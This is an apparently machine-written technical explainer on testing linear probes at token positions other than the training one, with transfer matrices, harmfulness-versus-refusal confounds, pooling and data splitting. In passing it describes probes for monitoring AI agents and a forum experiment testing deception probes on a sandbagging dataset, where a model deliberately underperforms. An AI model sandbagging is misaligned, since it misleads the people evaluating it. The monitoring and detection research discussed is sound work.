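# Testing a linear probe at a different token position from the one it was trained on

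## Token positions, linear probes and the question of copying or re-encoding

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they contain information about some property of the input, such as the language of a sentence or the truth of a statement. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes separate activations for each one, so researchers have to choose a token position for the probe. They usually train and test it at the same position, using new texts for the test. A good score shows that the probe can read the property at that position, but not how the activations there relate to those at other positions.

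In a variant of the experiment, researchers train a probe at one token position, freeze it, and test it at another. If it still separates the two classes, the activations at both positions represent the property in a similar way. If it fails but a new probe trained at the second position succeeds, the property is present there in a different form. The result is evidence about how a model passes information along a text. It also matters in practice because a monitor trained on users' requests may have to run on the model's replies.

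### One activation vector per position and layer

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict each token from the tokens before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture as a series of additions. Each token enters as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total at one position is the residual stream. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces 640 vectors, not counting the embeddings, and a researcher can record any one of them and fit a probe to it.

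Two kinds of component do the adding. A feed-forward block computes its update at a position from the vector at that position alone. An attention block consists of several heads, and each head adds to position i the sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here x_j is the vector at position j after the previous layer, a_ij is the weight for how strongly position i draws on position j, and W_OV is a learned matrix that the head applies at every position. Within the layer, one position's vector can influence another's only through this sum. The sum stops at j = i, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

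The formula also imposes an order across layers. Heads in layer 15 take the output of layer 14 as input, so a summary that the model completes at layer 14 of an early position can reach a later position only from layer 15 on. Much later layers can still read it, because the additive stream preserves what earlier layers wrote unless something overwrites it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes attention heads that recover information many layers after the model wrote it at another token.

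Information can also pass from one position to later ones through the generated text. The model uses the final vector at the last position to pick the next word, which becomes the input at the following position. If a reply begins with "Sorry", the model can detect the refusal from the word itself at every later position.

### The three positions of the running example

Let the property be whether a user's request is harmful. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, every causal language model continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has had chat training. Software therefore has to flatten a conversation into one sequence, and it inserts special tokens to mark whose turn it is. For the request "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" a common layout gives this sequence, slightly simplified (a real tokenizer would split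 "neighbour's"):

| Places | Tokens | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | marker that opens a turn; "user"; line break | before the instruction |
| 4–11 | How; do; I; pick; my; neighbour's; lock; ? | instruction |
| 12–16 | marker that closes a turn; line break; marker that opens a turn; "assistant"; line break | template tokens |
| 17 onwards | the model's reply | response |

In the running example, harmfulness is read at three positions: the last token of the instruction (the question mark at place 11), the last template token (the line break at place 16, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply), and a token inside the response (for example, place 21). Templates differ between models. Llama 2's has only a closing instruction marker between the instruction and the reply.

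The harmless request "How do I fix my neighbour's lock?" has the same question mark at position 11 and the same line break at position 16. The embeddings at those positions are identical for the two requests, so any difference a probe detects there must have come through attention.

The last instruction token and the last template token can both draw on the whole instruction, but they need not hold the same information. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared these two positions in three chat models. At the last instruction token, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. Leaving the template tokens out of the prompt also cut the refusal rate for harmful requests, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama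 2 7B. The drop alone proves little, because a prompt without those tokens is also unlike anything in the chat training data. The clustering is better evidence that the template tokens do more than separate the request from the reply.

### Probes, scores and the transfer matrix

A linear probe scores an activation x as

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and compares s with a threshold. The weight vector w picks out one direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation lies. Everything perpendicular to w is invisible to the probe. For graded properties the same formula predicts a number instead of a class. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted such a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict how strongly the model Gemma-3-27B preferred each one. They took the activation at the token that closes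 the user's turn (place 12 in the table), and on held-out tasks the predictions correlated at about 0.87 with the measured preferences.

A good probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports near-perfect or perfect decoding of a task at prompt positions where overwriting the activation never switched the task.

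The most common metric for a probe of a yes/no property is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful requests score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.0. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and one below 0.5 means that the probe ranks negative examples above positive ones more often than not.

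AUROC's advantage over plain accuracy appears when the probe is tested at another position. Suppose all six of those scores are lower by 3 there. With the threshold still at zero, the probe labels all six requests harmless and its accuracy falls to 50%, but the ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.89. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, recommend a threshold-free measure for this reason.

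Some papers report d' instead, the distance between the two classes' mean scores in standard deviations of the score. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, the two measures convert into each other:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a d' of 1, 0.92 to 2, and 0.98 to 3. High AUROC values crowd together just below 1 and d' pulls them apart again, up to a limit that the size of the test set imposes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses the formula both for probes and for the models' own answers, and with his cap on extreme values 100 pairs of statements allow a d' of at most 3.64. A negative d' means an inverted ranking.

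With three positions there are nine combinations of training and test, and a transfer matrix lists them all. The numbers below are invented.

| Probe fitted at | Tested at last instruction token | Tested at last template token | Tested at response token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Last template token | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Response token | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

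The diagonal holds the native scores, which are each probe's scores on held-out examples at the position where it was trained. They run from 0.93 to 0.97, so harmfulness is decodable at all three positions. Each row shows one probe tested at different positions. The instruction probe, in the top row, scores 0.90 at the last template token, where the native score is 0.97, and is close to chance in the response. Each column compares different probes on the same activations. In the right-hand column, the response probe scores 0.93 and the instruction probe scores 0.58. Harmfulness is therefore still decodable in the response, but no longer along the direction that expressed it at the end of the instruction. The 0.58 alone would not show this, because the instruction probe would also score near chance if the response activations no longer encoded harmfulness.

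The two cells for transfer between instruction and template are also unequal, at 0.90 in one direction and 0.74 in the other. A difference in signal strength is one of several possible causes of this asymmetry.

### Copied, re-encoded or recomputed

Harmfulness is decodable at place 11 and again at place 16. How did it get to place 16?

The later position may hold the property because the model copied it forward. In that case, the model computes at the question mark (place 11) that the request is harmful, and heads at place 16 then attend to place 11 and copy the result. Or the model may recompute the property at place 16. Heads there would attend to "pick", "neighbour's" and "lock", and the following layers would derive harmfulness from those words without using the earlier summary. The architecture permits both. In Laubrock's account of a prompt that presents a text and then asks about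 it, information about the text reaches the answer position through the question's tokens, but the answer position also has direct access to the text at every layer.

Re-encoding means that the later position represents the same property as the earlier one, but along a different direction in activation space. The term applies however the information reached the later position.

An attention head can copy a property from one token position to another without preserving the direction that represents it. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ at position 11, on average, by a vector u. A head that attends to position 11 with weight a delivers the difference a·uW_OV to position 16. This difference points along u only if the matrix W_OV maps u to a multiple of itself. If W_OV instead rotates u by ninety degrees, a probe along u does not detect the difference in the head's output, even though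 the head has transferred the property without any loss.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) examines small networks trained on sequences in which a fixed linear rule yields each term from the last. The heads in the first layer behave roughly like copying heads for the token embeddings, yet on average 84.15% of what they move lies in directions orthogonal to the embedding space. This percentage is specific to a toy task, and there is no reason to expect it in a chat model. In general, though, the formula allows a head to copy and write in other directions at the same time.

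Recomputation can preserve the direction. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that runs at position 11 and again at position 16 may well write its result along the same direction both times. Information can therefore be either copied or recomputed, and in both cases its direction can stay the same or change. A transfer matrix measures only how well the direction carries over between positions, so using it to infer whether the information was copied or recomputed requires further argument.

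The later position may instead hold a different property that correlates with the one of interest, a case none of these terms covers. If the last template token mainly carries refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found, a harmfulness probe could still score well there, because models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones.

### The origin of the design in brain recordings

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, with moments in time instead of token positions. After a person hears an unexpected sound, for several hundred milliseconds a classifier can tell from the recorded brain activity that the sound was unexpected. Either one lasting pattern of activity or a series of short-lived patterns, each leading to the next, could explain this.

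King and Dehaene proposed the temporal generalization method to tell such cases apart. It trains a separate classifier at each time point and tests it at every time point, which gives a matrix with training time in the rows and test time in the columns. They simulated seven kinds of dynamics to show what the method can distinguish. A single process that persists gives a square block of high scores, because every classifier works at every moment. A chain of brief processes gives a narrow diagonal. A pattern that disappears and later returns gives high scores in a patch away from the diagonal, or below-chance scores there if its polarity has reversed. The persistent process, the chain and the returning pattern produce indistinguishable curves when each classifier is tested only at its own time point, so telling them apart requires the rest of the matrix.

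Real recordings show both main patterns. In one experiment, volunteers heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was either the same or different, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) measured their brains' magnetic fields. From about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound, classifiers could tell a different sound from a repeated one, but each worked only briefly, so the matrix was diagonal. The later response to rare versus frequent melodies produced a square pattern.

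Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, applied the method to language production. They recorded 35 skilled typists with MEG or scalp electrodes while the typists wrote out sentences they had just memorized. The identity of a letter was decodable for 1.1 seconds around its keystroke, but a decoder fitted at the keystroke itself generalized for only 280 milliseconds. For words, the figures were 2.8 seconds and 360 milliseconds. The information stayed available while its form changed. Up to five successive letters were decodable from a single instant of brain activity. According to the researchers, the changing form prevents these letters from interfering with one another because each occupies a different subspace.

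A diagonal in whole-brain recordings could result from activity moving from one region to the next alone. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) reports the same changing code inside small patches of cortex, so movement between regions cannot be the whole explanation.

The analogy between brains and language models is close, but they differ in how they keep past information. A person's past brain state is gone, so whatever they still know about the sound must be in the present state. In a transformer, attention can still read the vectors at all earlier positions. The vector at a response token may carry no information about harmfulness, yet the model can still retrieve that information from position 11 when it is needed at a later token. A low native score at one position is therefore not evidence that the model has lost the information.

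### Transfer across positions and other kinds of transfer

Language model research has no settled name for testing a probe at a different token position from the one it was trained on. It can be called cross-position transfer, generalization across tokens or probe transfer, but "probe transfer" also covers quite different experiments. Laubrock uses that term for moving probes between a base model and its post-trained version at a fixed position. Gilg and colleagues fitted probes while the model played one persona and tested them while it played another, for all ordered pairs of seven personas. Their matrix has the same layout as a position matrix, with personas instead of positions as the rows and columns.

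Transfer across layers is the easiest kind to confuse with transfer across positions. In that test, a probe is trained at one layer and tested at another for the same token, such as layers 12 and 20 at position 16. The probe should transfer by default, because the vector at layer 20 is the vector at layer 12 plus what the eight layers between have added, and a direction persists unless later layers overwrite it. Positions 11 and 16 have separate residual streams that start from the embeddings of different tokens, and attention must carry any information about the request to position 16. An AUROC of 0.90 between the two positions at a fixed layer therefore needs more explanation than the same AUROC between neighbouring layers at one position.

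## Choosing the positions, the label and the texts

The running example uses three fixed positions and one label, harmfulness. A researcher setting up such an experiment has to choose the positions, the label and the texts, and a poor choice can lower a transfer score even if the model represents the property the same way at every position.

### Which tokens to record

The last token of the instruction is the first position whose vector can reflect the whole request. At place 7 the model has only processed "How do I pick", which could also begin a harmless question about choosing a paint colour. But the last instruction token varies from prompt to prompt. It may be a question mark, a full stop or a word, and its embedding is part of the vector. If harmful requests in the dataset end in a question mark more often than harmless ones, a probe can score well by detecting punctuation alone.

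Template tokens are the same for every prompt, which removes that problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives several reasons for recording at the last position of the prompt. The model has generated nothing yet, the vector summarizes the whole prompt, and it is a single linear projection away from the scores for the first answer token. But this closeness to the output is also a drawback, because in the final layers the vector at position 16 determines the first word of the reply, and a probe there may detect "Sorry" versus "Sure" instead of harmfulness.

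Gilg and colleagues fitted preference probes at two earlier tokens in the template phase, the end-of-turn token and the role marker. At both positions, the probe directions fell into two nearly orthogonal families, one for layers 2 to 17 and one for layers 29 to 59. A comparison between positions should therefore keep the layer fixed, or at least stay within one family.

Response tokens are harder to line up, because the twentieth token of one reply may have nothing in common with the twentieth token of another. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers, and tried to read the final answer from the activations with a small scoring model. Accuracy was 18.2%, which is chance level, sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer. It was 39.3% four tokens before, 85.7% one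 token before and 38.9% two tokens after. A probe at token 50 of each response would mix replies from every stage of this rise and fall. Aligning replies on an event, such as the first mention of the answer, is better than aligning them by token count.

A badly chosen position can reverse a result. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether probes learn a general distinction between two roles by training them on the pairs doctor/nurse and teacher/student and testing them on driver/passenger. With activations from the last token of the sentence, accuracy was 0.283, far below chance. With the same kind of test and the same kind of activation at the entity token, accuracy was above chance. A researcher who had recorded only the last token would have concluded that the model has no general representation of the roles.

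A prompt can sometimes be laid out to create the positions that a comparison needs. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what changes when a model has to judge whether an answer is correct. They put the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" after the proposed answer, so that there was a position where the model had processed the answer but not yet the request to judge it. Separate probes reached an AUROC of 0.741 at the last token of the proposed answer, 0.812 after the question and 0.818 just before the verdict. The first probe, applied unchanged at the two later positions, scored 0.703 and 0.730. Correctness was therefore easier to decode after the question, but the direction learned before the question captured none of that improvement.

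### Input, decision or output

"Harmful" describes the request, "refused" describes the model's decision, and "begins with Sorry" describes the output. In ordinary data the three labels almost always agree, so a probe trained on one can be mistaken for a probe of another.

Suppose a model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones, and a probe perfectly detects refusal and detects nothing else. Scored against harmfulness, the probe reaches an AUROC of (1 + 0.96 − 0.02)/2 = 0.97, which doesn't reveal that it ignores harmfulness.

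The remedy is a crossed design, with test examples in which the labels disagree:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | How do I pick my neighbour's lock? | Create a fake news article about a political candidate |
| **Harmless request** | How do I strangle options to maximise my money? | How do I fix my neighbour's lock? |

The two lock questions are invented, while the other two cells follow examples from Zhao and colleagues. Llama 3 8B refused to answer the question about options, apparently because of the word "strangle". Llama 2 7B refused a request for a fake news article with the template tokens in place but complied without them. With equal numbers of texts in all four cells, the pure refusal probe scores 1.0 against the refusal labels and 0.5 against the harmfulness labels.

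Zhao and colleagues built their comparison of the last instruction token and the last template token on such cases. At each position and layer they computed the mean activation of refused harmful requests and the mean activation of accepted harmless ones. These are the uncrossed cases, where both labels agree. Then they took the crossed cases and measured which mean each was closer to, using the score

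$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where h is the activation and cos is the cosine similarity. A positive score puts the request on the side of the refused harmful ones.

At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly had positive scores, and harmless requests that it refused mostly had negative ones. Both groups switched sign at the last template token, so the scores there followed refusal instead of harmfulness. The switch appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested every token from two places before the end of the instruction to the end of the template, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only one where both groups' scores matched harmfulness in all three models.

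Crossed cases are scarce, and collecting them can introduce other differences. The models refused almost everything in two standard collections of harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added a third, Sorry-Bench, which has categories that models often accept. Accepted harmful requests were easier to collect for the last instruction token, because the models refuse less when the template tokens are missing. Without those tokens, the refusal rate of Qwen2 7B fell from 98% to 81.3%, and the rates of the two Llama models also dropped. The prompts labelled "accepted" can therefore differ between the two positions, and the requests themselves may differ in topic or wording. A stricter test would use the same requests at both positions, labelled by whether the model accepted them under the full template.

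The clustering is correlational, so the researchers also ran a steering experiment, adding a direction to the model's activations while it processed a prompt. They took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token (the mean for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones) and a refusal direction from the last template token. Adding either one to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, and in Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Both directions still pushed the models towards refusal, so the researchers could not tell from refusal rates alone whether they represent different properties.

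To test whether a direction makes the model treat a request as harmful or only promotes refusal, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to the request, such as whether the prompt could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, which means that the refusal-like answer, "No", is the correct one for a harmless request. On such a request, the answer should flip to "Certainly" if the direction makes the model treat the request as harmful, and stay "No" if it only promotes refusal.

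In Qwen2, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Other wordings of the question and Llama 3 gave similar results.

The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question. They applied the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template, because applying it to the instruction tokens alone had almost no effect. The two conditions therefore differ in the tokens steered as well as the direction used. Even so, the opposite effects are hard to explain if both directions represent one variable, and they also fit the crossed cases, which come from a separate method.

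If a harmfulness probe works at position 11 but fails at position 16, harmfulness is not necessarily encoded differently at position 16. The activations there may mostly reflect refusal, and a new probe trained on them with harmfulness labels may succeed only because refusal predicts those labels. The native score would then be high and the transfer score low, which is the same pattern that re-encoding would produce. Scoring both probes on crossed cases, where harmfulness and refusal disagree, distinguishes the two explanations, because the native probe will keep its high score on those cases only if it detects harmfulness rather than refusal.

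The same problem arises inside the response. While a model reasons in writing, its activations may reflect the answer it will end up with or just the next word. Han and colleagues separated the two by recording activations just before the model named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. They then trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The next mention is easier to guess because it can only be one of the K − 1 wrong candidates, while the final answer can be any of the K. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was 96.6% accurate, against 23.4% for guessing, and the probe for the final answer was 22.1% accurate, against 18.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 86.7% for the next mention and 24.0% for the final answer.

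This result was reversed for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on multiple-choice knowledge questions, where the final answer was much more readable than the next mention. The model, task, positions and reader all differed from those in the first experiment, so Han and colleagues could not say which difference reversed the order. Their first experiment also covers only correct solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate early, 353 of them for Qwen3.5-4B.

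Jang and colleagues found the two kinds of label mixed at a single position. Under the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", a correct answer goes with "Yes", so a probe just before the verdict could be detecting either correctness or the coming word. When they changed "correct" to "incorrect" in the question, the AUROC of the frozen probe fell from 0.815 to 0.650. Halfway through the network, the wording made almost no difference (0.786 and 0.783), and the gap appeared only in later layers. They compared activations for the same answer under different instructions, found the few directions that changed consistently, and removed them from the probe. The AUROC under the negated question then rose to 0.802, which showed that the activations still contained correctness, mixed with information about how to express it.

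Some labels change with position by definition. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains probes to predict the length of a reply. At the end of the prompt, the target is the total number of tokens in the reply, and at each response token, it is the number remaining. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average error with Llama 3.1 8B was 42.3 tokens for the total and 34.5 for the number remaining. Both targets are reasonable, but if a probe were trained on one and tested on the other, that cell of the transfer matrix would compare two different quantities.

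A label definition can also let a probe rely on the answer format. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) labels activations recorded before any reasoning with the model's eventual answer, yes or no. It randomly assigns the contents of options A and B in each example and maps every answer back to its meaning. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by detecting a general preference for the letter A.

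### Before or after the decision

A high score at the last template token and a high score in the response support different claims, even for the same label, because activations in the response can simply reflect the words the model has already written.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, measured this difference on a large scale. They gave 35 model configurations 5,144 situations that involve a conflict of values. The models rated proposed responses one at a time, chose between two of them, wrote free answers, and later chose between their own free answer and a prepared one. During generation, the researchers stored activations at the last prompt token, at the first and last tokens of the output, and as an average over the whole output. They then fitted linear probes to predict what the model had answered. These are the median scores for instruction-tuned models:

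| Task | Metric | Last prompt token | After the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one response | rank correlation | 0.813 | 0.874 |
| Choosing between two responses | balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.772 |
| Values expressed in a free answer | rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.314 |
| Choosing between own and prepared answer | balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.635 |

The scores are higher after the output in every task, which is unsurprising because the vector there includes the answer itself. Choosing the position with the best score would therefore mean choosing the later one, but success there shows only that a probe can decode the completed answer, not when the model arrived at it. For this reason, Chetvergov and colleagues allow a pre-decision interpretation only for the last prompt token.

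The last row is the clearest case. The median probe was at chance at the end of the prompt (0.5 for balanced accuracy), so the 0.635 after the output is not evidence of an earlier decision. The chance result does not rule out an earlier decision either, because the probes worked on activations compressed to 256 numbers and could have missed a weak or nonlinear signal.

A probe that scores well at the end of the prompt can't have read the answer off the output, but it may still be detecting something other than a decision, such as the kind of situation the prompt describes. Some situations push almost any model towards the same choice, so a probe could predict that choice by detecting the situation alone.

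The boundary between "before" and "after" the decision depends on how the response is worded, and it can fall later than the first response token. In one format that Jang and colleagues used, the model had to reply with a full sentence stating that the proposed answer was correct or incorrect. Both versions of the sentence begin with the same four tokens, so a probe at the fourth response token would still come before the verdict. In the running example, by contrast, a reply that opens with "Sorry" puts every position from place 17 on after the decision.

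With long replies, researchers have to check that the text a probe uses does not already state the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a probe on the prompt and the first 48 tokens of a reply to predict whether the eventual answer will be correct. It keeps only the 412 of 530 replies that had not stated an answer by then. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 on these replies. A classifier given only the words of the same prompt and 48 tokens reached 0.641, so part of the prediction was available from the text alone. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, which makes both numbers uncertain.

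### Responses from the model and responses supplied to it

To get activations from a response, researchers can either let the model write the response or place an existing text after the template tokens and run the model over it.

The second method does not distort the vectors if the text is the model's own, because the vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, not on whether the model generated them or received them as input. Han and colleagues measured how much more readable the next mention was than the final answer, and got 0.696 in the original run and 0.694 after feeding the texts back in. The tokens must match exactly, however. Chetvergov and colleagues avoided this issue by storing everything during generation and forbidding a second pass.

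When the model did not write the text, a label such as "refused" or "deceptive" describes the writer rather than the model. If a researcher puts "Sure, here is how" after a harmful request, the model has not agreed to anything, so activations at those tokens cannot reveal a decision to comply. Labels that describe the input or the visible text remain valid. Correctness is a property of the text, so supplied responses should work for it. Jang and colleagues trained a correctness probe on answers that the judging model had written itself, then applied it to another model's answers to the same questions. Its AUROC was within 0.009 of that of a probe trained directly on the other model's answers.

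For testing transfer into the response, supplying the text has one large advantage over letting the model write it. When the model writes its own responses, it begins with "Sorry" after one request and "First" after another, and a probe at place 17 can separate the two by the token's embedding. If the researcher instead adds the same neutral opening, "Let me think about that", after both lock questions, every token from place 12 onwards is identical. If a harmfulness probe trained at place 11 still separates the requests inside that opening, the wording of the reply cannot be the reason.

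The drawback is that the model might never have written this opening itself, and its activations on unlikely text may be unusual. Using both kinds of response helps to check whether the probe depends on the wording of the model's own replies. It may do so if it transfers only to those replies, but if it also transfers to a fixed reply, the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

### Pooling over several tokens

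Many studies average activations over a span instead of choosing one token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) averages over the last 8 tokens of the prompt. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) monitors AI agents that call external tools, and averages over the last 32 tokens before an action. It excludes the current step's output from the prompt, so the average includes nothing the model wrote while taking the action. The larger window is meant to stabilize the signal while keeping the amount of computation manageable as the agent runs.

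For a linear probe with fixed weights, pooling has a simple meaning. The score of an average is the average of the scores:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_t + b)$$

If the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests differ by 2 at 5 of 100 tokens and are the same at the other 95, they differ by only 0.1 after averaging. Averaging also reduces random noise, so pooling can help when the signal is spread across many tokens and hurt when it is limited to a few. Some researchers rescale each pooled vector to unit length before applying the probe, in which case the equation no longer holds exactly.

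A forum experiment from September 2026 shows how strongly the choice of span can affect a result. The experimenter trained probes on role-played dialogues with honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on responses from a sandbagging dataset, where a model deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice questions. A 70-billion-parameter model had written all the texts, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B only processed them. In one condition the responses kept their original form. In the other, a fixed one-sentence template replaced each response and stated only the selected answer. The probes ranked the 912 test responses as follows:

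| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same change to the texts raised the score under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter later found that the code had treated the continuation of some training replies as a new message. Correcting this changed the difference only slightly, to 0.395.

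The experiment does not isolate pooling as the cause. Each rule had its own probe, trained on activations pooled by that rule, so the comparison changes both the span and the probe's direction. The template also removed the reasoning on which a response's label was based, and it always put the answer near the end, inside the four-token window. Only one model was used for confirmation, and it belonged to the same family as a model from the exploratory phase. In that phase, the template had almost no effect on Gemma 2 9B under full-response pooling. Three of the four scores are also below 0.5, so neither rule yields a usable detector. The results do still show that an AUROC for "the response" is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which tokens were averaged.

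Pooling also complicates a transfer matrix. If the instruction probe is trained on a single token and tested on averages over a hundred response tokens, the training and test activations differ in both position and pooling. Adding a cell for a single response token next to the pooled one shows how much of a drop in performance is due to the averaging.

### Keeping each prompt on one side of the split

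Ordinary probing experiments split the examples at random into a training set and a test set. This is risky in a transfer experiment because the same prompt can supply a training activation at one position and a test activation at another, and the two have a lot in common. For example, the activations at positions 11 and 16 can both contain information from the same words about the neighbour's lock. A probe that has learned to recognize this prompt at position 11 could recognize it again at position 16 and return the label it memorized. The score would then look like evidence of a shared representation of harmfulness, when the shared information was about locks.

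With 500 prompts and three positions, there are 1,500 vectors. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of them to training, the chance that a test vector has at least one of the two other vectors from its prompt in the training set is about 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Fitting a separate probe at each position does not prevent this overlap if each position gets its own random split, because about four fifths of the test prompts at position 16 will have been training prompts at position 11.

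The solution is to assign each prompt to a single data split and keep that assignment at every position. Chetvergov and colleagues split their data by situation, using 3,111 situations for training, 992 for choosing the layer and other settings, and 1,041 for the final test. Jang and colleagues divided their questions into five groups and kept all wordings and answer formats of a question in the same group. Replies sampled from the same prompt should also stay in the same split.

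Related prompts may also have to stay together. "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" and "How do I fix my neighbour's lock?" differ in one word, so a probe trained on one has an unfair advantage when tested on the other. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, with contrasting requests that share those words. It holds out each type of prompt together with its contrast, so the probe never trains on the vocabulary of the test group. Researchers should also use only the training prompts to estimate anything else, such as the mean and scale for standardizing activations. Confidence intervals need the same grouping. A thousand replies to 200 questions are not a thousand independent observations, so Jang and colleagues resampled whole questions to compute their intervals.

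## Fitting the probes and scoring every pair of positions

Once the researcher has chosen the positions, the label and the split, the computation is short. In *Decoding sensor space data with generalization across time and conditions*, King, Gramfort and Engemann run temporal generalization on brain recordings in a few lines of Python. They train a classifier to tell sounds from pictures at each of 35 moments and test each classifier at all 35, which gives a matrix of 1,225 AUROC values. They train on trials with the sound or picture on the left and test on trials with it on the right, so no trial is used for both. With a language model, the researcher still has to decide how to choose the layer, how to normalize the activations and which scores to trust.

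### The procedure step by step

The steps assume 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and the three positions of the running example.

1. Write down the positions, the metric and the rule for choosing the layer before looking at any transfer score. Assign each prompt to the training or the test set for all positions at once.
2. Run the model over each full text and store the residual-stream vector at every chosen position and layer. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, this takes about 0.8 gigabytes.
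3. Take one position and one layer. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the training prompts, subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, and fit a logistic regression to the result.
4. Choose the strength of regularization (the penalty on large weights) by cross-validation among the training prompts at that same position.
5. Freeze the means, the standard deviations, w, b and the threshold.
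6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at the other positions. Score every frozen probe at every position, using the same test prompts in all nine cells.
7. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, refit all the probes and score them against the shuffled labels. Repeat this at least 100 times to see what scores arise by chance.
8. Draw a new test set from the old one at random with replacement, keeping all positions of a prompt together, and recompute the matrix. Do this 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of values for each cell.

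Step 4 matters because a probe with 4,096 weights and fewer than 1,000 training prompts could fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one. In common software, C controls the strength of the penalty, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* and *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models retrieve items from a list, both use C = 1. Researchers who tune C should ignore the scores at other positions, because picking the value that transfers best would overstate how well the probe transfers.

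A difference-of-means probe has no penalty to set. Its direction runs from the mean activation of one class to the mean of the other, and its threshold lies halfway between the two projected means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares such a probe with logistic regression to isolate the effect of the penalty. The comparison is worth making for transfer between positions too, because logistic regression also gives weight to directions that only help cancel noise at the training position, and the noise may be different at other positions.

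The chance level depends on the metric and the label. It is 0.5 for AUROC, 5% for the probe in *Shifting Mechanisms* that predicts an item's place in a list of 20, and about 1.2% for another probe in that paper that picks one of 82 objects. For a numerical target, the baseline is the error from a constant guess at the test position. *How Much is Left?* uses this kind of baseline for transfer between datasets, comparing the error in each off-diagonal cell with the error from always guessing the test set's median. Probes trained on natural-language data beat that baseline in 29 of 44 cells, while probes trained on synthetic data beat it in only 2 of 28. The baseline is even more important for transfer between positions, because a constant guess about the remaining length is already close near the end of a reply.

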